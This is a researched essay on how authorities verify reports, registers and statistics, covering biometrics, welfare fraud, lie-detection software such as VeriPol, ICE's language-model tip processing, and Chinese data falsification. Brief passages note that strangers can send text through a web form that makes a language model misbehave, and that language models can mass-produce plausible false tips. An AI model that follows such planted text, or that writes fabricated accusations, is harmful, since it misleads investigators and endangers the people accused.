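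The correction was also crude, because the bureau resurveyed 167 of Balochistan's 11,857 blocks and used the results to adjust blocks it had not revisited. An honest village could have its count cut because other villages had padded theirs, which would give it a reason to pad next time. Outsiders could not easily check the adjustments. Two months after the government approved the results, the bureau had still not published the figures for individual blocks, according to Dawn's *A digital fairy-tale*.

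Neither country ran a comparable count without tablets, so the tablets may still have reduced padding. Nagaland's count fell without tablets, after people in its hill districts had lost much of their reason to exaggerate.

### What a fingerprint proves

A biometric register makes it harder to invent people, because each entry needs a body. Enrolment usually goes like this:

1. A man comes to a desk and states his name, age and nationality. He may bring a birth certificate, or a village elder who vouches for him.
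2. An operator scans his fingerprints, irises or face.
3. Software turns the scan into a template, such as a list of the points where the ridges of a fingerprint end or split.
4. The software compares the template with every other template in the register to see whether he has enrolled before.
5. If it finds no match, the authority stores the template with the details he gave and issues him a number or a card.

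When a registered person later collects a payment, a machine compares a new scan with the stored template. A match shows that he is very probably the person who enrolled under his registration number. It doesn't show that he gave his real name or nationality when he enrolled.

Checking for duplicates in a large register requires very accurate scans. If two strangers' scans match by chance once in a million comparisons, a person joining a register of ten million will match about ten people already in it. India's national register holds ten fingerprints and two iris scans for each adult, which makes chance matches much rarer.

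A family that wants rations for an invented child can't enrol him in a biometric register, because there is no one to scan. It could borrow a neighbour's child, but then that child could not enrol again under his own name. Padding on the scale of Nagaland's would therefore be very difficult unless the operators helped. A real person can still make a false claim about himself, and the register will then link that claim to his biometrics for years.

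Thousands of Kenyan citizens who lived near refugee camps ended up in the refugee database. During droughts, families had registered their children as refugees to get food and medical care. In the High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), Sahal Abdi Amin said that his uncle had registered him at the Hagadera camp in 2003, when he was eight. Four years later his father took him home to start school. When he applied for an identity card after leaving school, officials refused. A vetting committee later cleared him as a Kenyan, but his name stayed in the refugee database and he still got no card.

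According to the petition, 14,762 people in Garissa and 4,952 in Wajir had passed vetting and were still waiting for cards. Their lawyer put the total at 40,000 double-registered Kenyans, The Standard reported. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that they could not open a bank account or get a driving licence without papers. The judge ordered the government to take everyone who had already passed vetting off the refugee database within 60 days. A week later, the same judge quashed the northern census results.

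UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, had taken fingerprints from many of these people. A system that matched them to their refugee records was working correctly, since they really had enrolled as refugees. But the government couldn't accept everyone who now claimed to be Kenyan, because a real refugee from Somalia might make the same claim. Fingerprints couldn't tell the two apart, so a committee had to examine their parents' papers and hear from people who knew the families. The judge therefore declined to declare anyone a citizen who had not yet been vetted.

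### Afghan payrolls and watchlists

The Afghan army had many ghost soldiers, men who existed only on the payroll or had stopped turning up. Commanders, who could pocket the pay, did most of the falsifying. In January 2016 the head of Helmand's provincial council told the Associated Press that about 40 percent of the forces registered in the province did not exist. The United States, which paid the salaries, began to require biometric enrolment, and a year later American officials said they had stopped paying more than 30,000 suspected ghosts.

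That was a success, but a scan only proves that a soldier was present on the day he enrolled. After the Afghan government fell in 2021, its former finance minister, Khalid Payenda, told the BBC that most of the 300,000 soldiers and police on the books had not existed. He said some commanders did not report deserters and dead men, and kept their bank cards. Payenda had served in the government that lost the war and may have exaggerated. Still, a commander could do this even if the soldier had enrolled honestly.

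American troops also scanned more than a million Afghans and used the records to find wanted men. This worked well when the authorities already knew whom they wanted. About 475 prisoners tunnelled out of a Kandahar prison in April 2011, and the *New York Times* reported that the authorities recaptured about 35 within days because their scans were on file. A fingerprint on part of a bomb could link a man to the bomb without an informer, although he might have sold the part without knowing what it was for.

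Other entries on a watchlist depended on what people said about a man. Troops who scanned his irises at a checkpoint could learn that he was on the list, but not whether he belonged there. If he had applied for a police job, an elder or an official might have vouched for him. A man with a powerful cousin could get a good reference more easily than one feuding with the district police chief. There is no public count of how many Afghans wrongly got onto the watchlist, or stayed off it, in this way.

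### Two experiments in India

Randomized trials in India give much better evidence on what biometrics can do about fraud. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied smartcards that the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced for pensions and for wages from a public jobs scheme, with recipients identified by fingerprint. A lottery decided which of 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people in total, got the cards first. The researchers measured leakage, the money the government paid out that never reached recipients, by comparing official records with what households said they had received.

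After two years, only about half of the payments in the early subdistricts went through the new system. Even so, leakage in the jobs scheme was about 13 percentage points lower there than the roughly 31 percent in the other subdistricts. Workers also got their money sooner, and the cards did not reduce access to either programme. Households may have misremembered what they received, but the lottery makes it unlikely that these errors were much more common in one group than in the other. Officials could still pay people who had no card, which left some room for fraud but protected pensioners whose cards had not arrived.

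Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, was stricter. It began to require customers at subsidised grain shops to prove their identity against Aadhaar, the national biometric register, and a lottery again decided which of 132 subdistricts went first. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that the requirement alone did not measurably reduce leakage. Even after a fingerprint confirms a customer's identity, the shopkeeper can still give her four kilos of rice and record five. The requirement also reduced benefits by about 10 percent for the roughly one quarter of families who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card.

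In 2017 the state began using the electronic sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and sent less to shops that should have had plenty. Leakage then fell sharply, but families also received less grain, because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing stock could pass the shortage on to them. Between 1.5 and 2 million genuine recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

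Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018 to remove what it called ghost beneficiaries. The Wire reported that the researchers' survey found close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. This could happen if ghosts are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cards belong to ghosts and the state cancels every card without a linked Aadhaar number. If 5 percent of the 980 genuine households have not managed to link theirs, the state will cancel 49 genuine cards along with the 20 ghost cards, so 71 percent of the cancelled cards will belong to genuine households. The state could avoid most of these mistakes by visiting the 69 addresses before cancelling any cards.

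## Whether software can tell true reports from false ones

Officials can check a few dozen ration cards by knocking on doors, but police who receive 10,000 tips can't visit everyone accused, so they might use software to choose the tips worth following up.

### How many false tips get through

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 tips are true, and the software passes 80 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones. It passes 400 true tips and 1,900 false ones, so the share that are true rises from 5 percent to about 17 percent. That would satisfy the ruler in the earlier example who punishes anyone at least 10 percent likely to be guilty, but detectives who followed up all 2,300 tips would still waste about five visits in six.

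More screens of the same quality would help a lot, as long as their mistakes were independent:

| Screening | True tips left | False tips left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| One screen | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Two independent screens | 320 | 380 | 46% |
| Three independent screens | 256 | 76 | 77% |

After three screens, the police have also discarded almost half of the true tips, one of which might have been about a bomb.

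The screens won't be independent if they both rely on information from the same side of a feud. Suppose one screen compares each tip with what a village elder says, and another compares it with old complaints in the police files. If the elder's family made most of those complaints, a false tip against its enemies will pass both screens. The police will still have about 1,900 false tips, but they will believe nearly half of the tips they kept are true.

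The base rate matters here too, and the police usually don't know it. If 2,000 of the 10,000 tips were true, one screen would leave 1,600 true tips and 1,600 false ones. If only 100 were true, it would leave 80 true tips and 1,980 false ones.

### Working out who is reliable

An authority could also judge a tip by who sent it. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how often each source is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. They had in mind doctors who record different things about the same patient. Applied to informers, it works roughly like this:

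1. For each suspect, the software takes the majority's answer as provisionally true.
2. It calculates how often each informer disagrees with those provisional answers, counting wrongful accusations separately from missed enemies.
3. It works out the answers again, giving more weight to the informers who seemed more accurate.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

Comparing reports from several informers can work well when the informers make independent mistakes. If three informers are each right 80 percent of the time, even a simple majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time.

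Liars who coordinate can defeat software that rates informants by how often they agree with one another. Suppose an officer asks five villagers about the same ten men, two of whom are rebels. Two villagers answer correctly about all ten. The other three are cousins of the rebels and agree beforehand to clear them and accuse two men from a family they dislike. Because the cousins are the majority, the software starts by accepting all their answers. It then calculates that the cousins are always right and that the honest villagers were wrong about four of the ten men, so it gives the honest villagers less weight in the next round. If the officer uses the same ratings next year, he may believe one cousin over both honest villagers.

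Software can count people who report together as one source, but this doesn't reliably separate false reports from true ones. Several tips might come from the same phone, use the same odd phrase or arrive within an hour of each other. But honest neighbours who see the same truck also tend to call at the same time, and liars can wait a day and use their own words. In the example, the three cousins agree with one another about every man, and so do the two honest villagers. If the software counts each group as one source, the count is one against one, which gives no basis for preferring either.

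The officer needs evidence from outside the village's reports, such as the result of a search. If he finds a radio transmitter in the house of a man the cousins cleared, he learns that all three made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of collusion than shared correct answers, because people who tell the truth will agree without colluding.

The method also needs several sources to report on the same people. An army's paid informers might do that if they report every week, but most denouncers write only once, about one person. The lodger who told the Gestapo that her landlords had cut off her electricity during the May Day broadcast was the only person who reported it.

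### Judging the words of a report

When there is nothing to check a tip against, software can still examine how the person wrote it. Researchers have tried this for decades, usually by training software on statements they believe to be true or false. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 25 years of this work and estimated that such software is right 74.4 percent of the time when half of the statements are lies. People judging statements without help do little better than chance.

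If software with that accuracy made mistakes equally often on true and false tips, it would pass 372 of the 500 true tips and about 2,430 false ones. About 13 percent of the tips it passed would be true, a smaller share than with the screen in the first example.

Such software might do even worse on real tips. About 42 percent of the studies that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used fake reviews, such as praise for a hotel the writer had never visited. Only 12 percent used statements that researchers could verify. When researchers tested about a quarter of the models on data from a different source, accuracy fell by nearly 5 percentage points on average. In some earlier studies, software trained on one kind of lie did no better than chance on another. When nine in ten statements were true, or nine in ten were false, the reviewed models' predicted accuracy was 83.6 percent, lower than the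 90 percent a program would get by always guessing the more common answer.

False denunciations often contain a lot of truth, as the lodger's did. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested software on mostly true accounts into which people had put lies. The best model, a version of the language model Llama 3 trained further for the task, was right 64 percent of the time.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found an even more basic problem when it separated lying from being wrong. It counted a person as a liar if he argued for something he didn't believe, even if his claim was true. Models that had done well on other data fell to near chance. Large language models labeled most texts truthful, partly because they treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty. That may work for a claim about geography, but a model has no way to check whether a farmer keeps a rifle in his barn.

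### Tests of language models as lie detectors

In the meta-analysis, large language models did about 1 percentage point worse than simpler statistical methods, even though they can follow an argument and notice when it contradicts itself. Researchers mostly just asked these models for a verdict. Models that researchers had trained further for lie detection beat the simpler methods by 3.5 points. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the meta-analysis doesn't cover later models.

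Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court trials and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Each model judged every statement 14 times, each time with a summary of one of seven psychological theories of lying. Half of the runs also included passages from academic works on that theory, which made no difference to accuracy. Of the 39,200 judgments, 54.6 percent were correct, which is about what people achieve.

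The choice of theory affected how often the models classified statements as true much more than it affected their accuracy, which ranged only from about 51 to 59 percent across all seven theories. Models classified only 32 percent of the statements as true when they used the theory that honest people offer details somebody could check, and 88 percent when they used the theory that people are honest by default. An official could therefore rewrite the instructions to make a tip line's messages look mostly honest or mostly false, without getting much better at telling them apart.

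None of the four models was the strongest available when the paper came out in August 2026, and GPT-4o was more than two years old. A stronger model might do better, particularly with a long statement that contradicts itself, but a short, consistent lie about a neighbour may contain no clue that any model could detect.

The best result for language models that Markowitz and Levine mention is nearly 80 percent, from a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues that used transcripts of real trials. The speakers had a lot to lose, which makes the result seem encouraging. But researchers commonly infer who lied in such trials from the court's decision, so if a jury convicted an innocent man, his honest denial would count as a lie. A model may therefore score well by matching the court's decisions.

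### VeriPol

Spain's police used lie-detection software called VeriPol on real reports of robberies and similar thefts for six years. It estimated how likely each report was to be false, for instance because somebody wanted insurance money for a phone. Most people who invent a robbery do not name the robber, so these reports were not denunciations. They are still the closest large-scale test of whether software can detect false denunciations, because some people were lying to the police in writing.

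*Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) describes software trained on 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, of which an experienced officer had judged 534 true and 588 false. The software learned which words and grammatical patterns were more common in each group. Reports that mentioned a bus, a number plate or a doctor were more likely to be true, while those that mentioned a lawyer, insurance or a helmet were more likely to be false. False reports also tended to be shorter and to say more about the stolen goods than about the attack.

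VeriPol's labels matched the officer's on 91.5 percent of reports it had not been trained on. Two other officers who read a sample of the same reports agreed with his labels 76 and 73 percent of the time. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues took this as evidence that VeriPol outperformed the experts. But VeriPol was both trained and tested on one officer's judgments. If he wrongly distrusted short reports, VeriPol would have copied his mistake, and the test would have counted it as correct. He had also left out many reports he was unsure about, which probably made the test easier than ordinary police work.

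The test also contained far more false reports than the police normally find. VeriPol wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true reports, or about 10 percent, and caught 545 of the 588 false ones, or 93 percent. In 2015 the police proved that about 4 percent of all robbery reports were false. If that was the real share, VeriPol would flag 37 of the 40 false reports in every 1,000, along with about 93 true ones, so more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would really have been robbed. The developers thought the real share was much higher, because the department that was best at finding false reports had put it at about 57 percent. In that case, about 93 percent of the flagged reports would be false. The software could therefore be very useful or do a lot of harm, depending on the real share of false reports, which nobody knew.

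In June 2017 the developers tried VeriPol in ten police departments in Murcia and Málaga, for a week in each area. Officers questioned people whose reports it had flagged, and about 83 percent of them confessed to lying. Police closed far more false cases than they normally did in an entire June, although the paper gives the total as 64 in one place and 80 in another. Part of the increase may have come from the extra attention, since experts visited and officers went through all of that year's open cases. The developers called 83 percent a lower bound on VeriPol's accuracy, because some liars might not have confessed. That holds only if nobody confessed falsely, and a real robbery victim might sign a confession to go home after a policeman told her that software had flagged her report as false.

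The police introduced VeriPol nationwide in 2018. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* reports that they had used it on about 84,000 complaints by October 2020, and that an interior ministry source said it flagged about one in 20. That rate is hard to reconcile with the published tests, because software that wrongly flags 10 percent of true reports should flag at least one report in ten, even if nobody is lying. The police may have used a stricter setting, or the source may have been counting something else.

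Officers also told AlgorithmWatch that they never wrote down exactly what a complainant said. Their VeriPol training covered how to write reports that the software could process. One officer said the word "pocketknife" could be enough for VeriPol to classify a report as true. The software was therefore analysing the officer's wording, and might have rated a false report written by a sympathetic officer as more likely to be true than an honest one written carelessly.

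Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) reports that police use of VeriPol fell from 49,702 complaints in 2019 to 3,762 in 2022. According to Civio, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024) criticised the small training sample, the 57 percent assumption and the lack of public information. The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. The interior ministry said this was because its results were not valid in court, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025) connects the decision to changes in European Union rules. After two years of requests, Civio could find no sign that Spain had ever published an independent test of how often VeriPol was right.

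### What people do with the software's answer

VeriPol's developers left the final decision to the officers. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how people use advice from such software. The researchers paid people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and trained a program to tell them apart. It classified 67 percent of the statements correctly, catching 81 percent of the lies but also labeling 47 percent of the true statements as lies.

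They then asked 2,040 other people to judge one statement each. These judges knew that half of the statements were lies, and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers divided them into four equal groups:

| What the judges got | Share who accused the writer of lying |
|---|---|
| No software | 19% |
| The software's answer, without asking | 30% |
| A chance to buy the answer for 5p | 32% |
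| The same offer, but no answer | 23% |

Without the software, people were reluctant to call anyone a liar. When they had to pay for the software's verdict, only about a third wanted it, but 85 percent of those who bought it and saw "lie" made the accusation. Among people who were shown a "lie" verdict without asking for it, 40 percent did. The buyers may have been more suspicious to begin with, although people who asked for the verdict and were refused it made accusations only slightly more often than people who hadn't asked, and that difference could have been chance.

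People also made fewer accusations when the software called a statement true. Only 13 percent of those who got its answer unasked accused the writer of lying, and 6 percent of those who bought it did. For an officer reading a denunciation, believing a false statement may be the more dangerous mistake, because he may send men to somebody's house. The people in the experiment risked only a bonus, so officers might be more careful than they were. But officers might also have less time, and might have to explain to a boss why they ignored the computer.

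### ICE's tip line

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) takes tips from the public by phone and through a web form. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025), an entry in the inventory of AI uses published by ICE's parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), describes a Palantir system that began operating on 2 May 2025. Large language models write a short English summary of each web tip, whatever its language, and recommend a category from a fixed list. The models are commercial and had no extra training on the agency's data. The stated aim is to save staff time and speed up action on tips in urgent categories.

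The entry doesn't describe any attempt to test whether a tip is true. A summary may accurately reflect a false tip, and could even make it more convincing. For example, three pages of rambling complaints about a neighbour's parking and his foreign friends might become one calm sentence about possible smuggling. The entry doesn't include information on whether this has happened, and an analyst can still read the original. A malicious tipster could also exploit the fixed categories. If he accuses the neighbour of trafficking children instead of overstaying a visa, the software may recommend a more urgent category.

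People check the reports afterwards. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line* (2025) summarises an official notice from December 2025, according to which research specialists search immigration and police databases and refer leads to other offices for investigation. These searches can establish whether the accused person exists and his immigration status. If a jealous man correctly reports that his ex-wife's new boyfriend has no visa, the report would therefore pass the check. If he adds that the boyfriend belongs to a gang, the databases may contain nothing that confirms or refutes the claim.

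Homeland Security classified the system as "not high-impact". According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), a use is high-impact, and requires more safeguards, when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A summary may not meet that definition if an analyst decides what happens next. But with thousands of tips waiting, a tip's category could determine whether an analyst reads it that week.

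A public web form also lets strangers send text straight to a language model, and they can sometimes write text that makes the model misbehave.

### Flooding a tip line

People can stop a tip line from working without deceiving anyone, by using up the staff's time. In April 2017 ICE opened VOICE, a phone line that offered information to victims of crimes committed by immigrants. It was not meant for reporting crimes, but opponents encouraged people to call and report space aliens. Snopes' *Immigrant Crime Hotline Stalls After Barrage of Prank 'Alien' Calls* (2017) gives figures from internal emails that The Verge later obtained. More than 16,400 calls arrived on the day after the launch. Just over 2,100 got into the queue, where some people waited 79 minutes, and staff answered 260. One official estimated that the line would need 400 more operators if this continued. An ICE spokesman had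 said publicly that the line "was not disrupted".

The evidence about ICE's actual tip line is much weaker. In January 2025, people on social media claimed that ICE had paused it because 90 percent of callers were reporting Elon Musk, the South African-born businessman then advising President Trump. In *ICE tip line not paused because of reports about Musk*, O'Rourke (2025) found that the claim came from a satirical account. When she called the line, a recorded message mentioned more calls than normal, but she found no evidence that Musk was the reason. In April, the White House posted the number online, and people urged each other to flood the line. The Daily Dot (2025) could not establish how many did.

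Software could easily reject absurd tips, such as reports of flying saucers. Plausible lies are harder to detect, and a language model can now write thousands of them, each in a different style. Suppose somebody adds 90,000 invented tips to the original 10,000. If the screen still passes 20 percent of false tips, it will pass 19,900 of them along with the 400 true ones, so about 2 percent of what it passes will be true. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need about 42 weeks to read them all, up from about five weeks without the invented tips.

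An authority can limit false reports by checking who is reporting. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital ministry launched eVorog, a Telegram chatbot for reporting Russian troops. Users had to identify themselves through Diia, the government's app for identity documents. This made it much harder for Russia to send thousands of false sightings from invented accounts and let the authorities trace anyone who lied.

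Identity checks don't show that a report is true, since a real Ukrainian could still mistake one kind of vehicle for another or work for the Russians. But comparing sources works far better for troop sightings than for denunciations. If forty people who don't know each other see the same column of tanks from different villages, their reports are close to independent, and few are likely to be motivated by a personal grudge. A denunciation may concern something only one person claims to have seen.

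The check also removes anonymity, so fear of retaliation could stop some true reports as well as false ones. A woman in an occupied town may be in danger if soldiers search her phone and find the chatbot.

### False evidence made with AI

A malicious accuser used to need an accomplice or physical evidence, such as the leaflet that a wife's lover in Düsseldorf hid in her husband's sofa. Now he can fake a recording at home. In January 2024, a recording spread in Pikesville, Maryland, in which the high school's principal appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats, and the school district removed him from the school while it investigated. Police later arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and said he had used AI to make the recording because the principal was investigating him over school money. Darien took a plea deal in 2025 and received a four-month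 jail sentence.

Experts found signs that the recording was fake, and police traced the email account that first sent it. The investigation took about three months, even though it took place in a peaceful suburb and the principal could publicly deny the remarks. Soldiers who received a similar recording of a village leader might raid his house within hours.

Fake recordings also make real ones less useful. A man recorded discussing a bomb plot can claim that somebody made the recording with AI, and a cautious officer might believe him. Software that detects fakes could help, but it would have the same trouble with base rates as software that detects lies. An officer would do better to ask who made the recording and on which device, and whether anyone else was in the room.

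### When people know what the software measures

A screen that works in a test may stop working once people learn what it looks for. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters treated this problem as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2016). One side announces a rule for accepting people, and the other side can then change whatever the rule measures. A liar who gains v from being believed and loses c(x, y) by changing his report from x to y will make the change when the rule accepts y and c(x, y) is less than v.

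Suppose a tip line's software counts the concrete details in each tip and passes any tip with at least seven. False tips contain three to six details and true ones eight to twelve, so at first it makes no mistakes. If liars then learn the rule and are willing to invent up to four more details, the software will pass every false tip. The authority could raise the requirement to eleven, which even a liar who started with six couldn't reach. But the software would then reject a true tip from a witness who noticed only eight details, unless she added three more.

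Hardt and his colleagues showed that, under some assumptions about how hard it is for people to adapt, an authority can calculate a rule that works nearly as well as possible against them. The authority has to know how hard each change would be for them, which may be hard to find out about a village it barely understands. The analysis still gives a good reason to prefer evidence that is hard to fake. A man can add a number plate to his story in a few seconds, but phone records are much harder to arrange.

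The words most useful to VeriPol for judging reports were easy to fake, and its developers published them. They noted that the model could show people how to get away with a false report. A liar could have mentioned a bus and a friend who saw everything, and left out his insurance. There is no public evidence that anyone did this, and officers' habit of rewriting complaints would have made it harder, since the liar didn't choose the final words. However, the officers could have learned which words made VeriPol classify a report as true.

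An authority can keep its rule for judging reports secret, but then an innocent person can't challenge it, and liars may still work it out. Someone can send five versions of the same accusation from five accounts and see which one brings the police. He may not need to know the rule, because he can ask a language model to make his story sound like an eyewitness account, with details such as the weather, the colour of the car and some uncertainty about the time.

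## Whether officials who run the system want false data found

A young man in a Greek village fell in love with a girl, but her brother got in the way. He told the local rebel committee that the brother was speaking against the organisation. A committee member later told Kalyvas that he had ignored the accusation because he knew about the romance. Software given only the text of the accusation would have lacked that information.

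Authorities let local militias, committees and policemen sort accusations because these people know who is feuding with whom. In return, Kalyvas writes, these local agents gain power over their communities. Their local knowledge helps them catch false reports, but they may also benefit from passing them on.

Local agents can also hold back accurate information. In June 1944 German troops arrested several men in the small Greek town of Ermioni on suspicion of belonging to EAM, the insurgent organisation that had ruled the town since 1943. An assembly of eighty townspeople voted in secret on fifteen suspects and decided that the Germans should deport more than half of them. The result surprised everyone, so a smaller committee sought advice in nearby Kranidi. People there had handed over six men in a similar way and had just learned that the Germans had shot them. The townspeople of Ermioni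 then freed all the prisoners, even though some probably had belonged to EAM, because they did not want their neighbours killed.

### The racket in San Pedro la Laguna

The Guatemalan army's agents in the town of San Pedro la Laguna staged fake battles and painted guerrilla slogans. As long as the army believed rebels had infiltrated the town, it had a reason to keep the agents in power, and they could go on extorting money from residents. Kalyvas takes the case from a 1988 study by Benjamin Paul and William Demarest.

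An outside officer could easily have mistaken these tricks for independent evidence. He might hear about shooting one night, see fresh slogans the next morning, and then ask the agents to explain both.

Paul and Demarest list many cases in which residents tried to tell the army about the racket but failed to convince it. One likely reason is that the army relied on the same agents to tell it which residents to trust. Anyone who complained about the army's men in a town supposedly full of guerrillas could also look like a guerrilla.

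The officers may have wanted accurate names. Another Guatemalan officer told villagers to bring him real guerrillas, not people they had quarreled with "over a piece of land, over a cow, over a woman". But he needed their help because he didn't know who the guerrillas were, so he couldn't easily tell whether the villagers had followed his instructions.

Asking other local people doesn't always solve this. US commanders in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar planned to ask local sheikhs to confirm or deny each name on a list of 1,400 people with suspected links to insurgents, but gave up the plan because few sheikhs would do so in front of other Iraqis. Appeals sometimes work better. In China after the revolution, a local official backed a malicious accusation and forced the victim to sell his property to pay the accuser, but a committee later reversed the verdict. Kalyvas thinks such reversals are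 rare in civil wars, partly because local agents can terrorise people who appeal.

### How quotas make false tips useful

Suppose a policeman has to arrest 20 people this month and has good evidence against 12. He receives a tip about another man. If he spends two days checking it and finds it is false, he is still eight arrests short and has two fewer days to make them. If he arrests the man without checking, he is only seven short. Exposing a false tip helps him only if his superiors credit him for it or punish him for wrongful arrests.

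Quotas can also grow. In July 1937 the Soviet leadership set limits for each region in a new campaign of repression, at first allowing the police to shoot about 75,000 people. Regional officials asked for higher limits, Moscow granted many of the requests, and the police eventually shot more than 380,000 people under the order. An official who asked for a higher limit then had to find more people to fill it, so he had little reason to check denunciations carefully.

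Rewards for killing enemies had a similar effect in Colombia, where soldiers murdered civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat. The soldiers invented these enemies themselves, without needing an informer to deceive them. The army had rewarded units for high body counts with benefits such as leave and medals. In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a Colombian tribunal, put the number of victims between 2002 and 2008 at no fewer than 6,402.

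Police officers can profit from suspicion even when they have no quota to meet. In British-ruled Malaya, according to an account that Kalyvas quotes, officers did not arrest people who paid a bribe, but could shoot anyone who refused and claim he was a communist sympathiser. Software that showed such an officer which accusations were false would not have stopped him, because he could extort money from an innocent man as easily as from a communist.

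### Growth figures and activity logs in China

The best statistical evidence on officials who falsify their own results comes from Chinese economic growth figures. Applying it to surveillance is an inference, but the incentives are similar because local officials supply the numbers their superiors use to judge them.

*Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) cites a leaked US diplomatic cable about Li Keqiang, later China's premier. In 2007 Li called GDP figures "man-made" and said he preferred to judge a province's economy by its electricity use, rail cargo and bank loans. He trusted the cargo and loan figures because railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so a false entry would affect somebody's bill.

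Wallace tested the GDP figures against electricity use. If officials exaggerate growth to look good when promotions are at stake, reported GDP growth should be higher relative to electricity growth in years when a province changes its leaders. Across 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, GDP growth minus electricity growth was about one percentage point higher in those years. The evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because in three of his four versions of the annual analysis the result was significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. Quarterly data showed a similar pattern.

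Some evidence is more favourable to the officials. Wallace notes that a national economic census in 2004 found provincial growth rates to be about right on average, though economists disagree about whether this was luck. Electricity figures can also be wrong. They were too low around 2000, when coal use was under-reported during a campaign to close small mines.

False figures did far more harm during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming that began in 1958. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to win praise, and the central government took its usual share of the reported amount. If a village harvested 100 tonnes of grain, reported 200 and owed 30 percent, it had to hand over 60 tonnes instead of 30, which left it with 40 instead of 70. This and the campaign's other policies caused a famine that killed about 30 million people.

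Central leaders sometimes seem to prefer false figures. During the global financial crisis, China's electricity production fell, and by early 2009 it was about 10 percent lower than a year before. But official GDP growth slowed only to 6.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. Wallace thinks this looks like national-level manipulation intended to keep up confidence. A leader who does this may still want accurate figures for himself, as Li did.

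In *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, Jiang and Wallace (2017) used machine learning to estimate a "plausible growth rate" and treated the difference from the official rate as a measure of falsification. They argue that leaders also learn about conditions through informal channels, which can substitute for official reports. Wallace's later research found less falsification by local officials who had personal ties to higher leaders, perhaps because leaders who can ask a trusted subordinate directly have less need of his statistics.

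A government can also change what it rewards, though officials can then falsify the new measure. In a review of Wallace's book *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022), Patricia Thornton recounts that President Xi Jinping warned in 2013 against treating officials as heroes for GDP growth alone.

Apps that track officials' activity can also record fake activity. Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app launched in 2019, gives users points for reading articles and watching videos. Some employers checked their staff's scores, and programmers published tools that earned the points automatically. The app could record that an account had opened an article, but not whether anyone had read it. In December 2023 China's internet regulators issued guidance against what officials call "formalism at the fingertips", which includes unnecessary check-ins and points rankings in government apps. The guidance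 shows that the central government saw a problem, but it doesn't show how much of the recorded activity was fake.

### China's automatic pollution monitors

China's air-pollution monitors provide the strongest evidence that automation can stop local officials from falsifying data. Local environment bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to the central government, which didn't check them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. From 2012 the government connected the monitors to a system that sent readings straight to the central government and published them every hour. If two nearby stations reported conflicting readings, the system alerted the central government.

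*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from 654 air-quality stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched to automatic reporting. The switch would not change actual pollution, so a sudden rise in the reported figures would suggest that officials had been lowering them. The study focused on PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide. The equipment that measured PM10 stayed the same, so a new instrument could not explain a rise.

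| Measure | Change at the switch |
|---|---|
| Officially reported PM10 | Up 35 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Officially reported nitrogen dioxide | Up 6% |
| Officially reported sulphur dioxide | No clear change |
| Satellite measure of particles in the air | No jump |
| Readings from US consulates in five cities | No significant jump |

The rise in PM10 was 35 percent of the average level after automation. The other rows make it hard to attribute the rise to a real change in the air. They also suggest a motive. The central government judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90 percent of the time, so officials had much less to gain from falsifying readings of the other two pollutants.

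Cities could choose to switch before their deadline, so some might have picked a season when falling pollution would hide the jump. Greenstone and colleagues looked separately at 84 cities that switched on the deadline and found an even larger rise of 57 micrograms. Compared with cities that had not yet switched, reported PM10 was still clearly higher up to a year after switching.

The results varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities with good enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a statistically significant rise, and in 12 the estimated rise was more than 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. It had no clear link to the share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption, so officials who took no bribes may have falsified readings too.

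Most of the improvement probably came from sending the instrument's readings directly to the central government instead of through officials. None of this required software that could recognise false data.

### Tampering with the monitors

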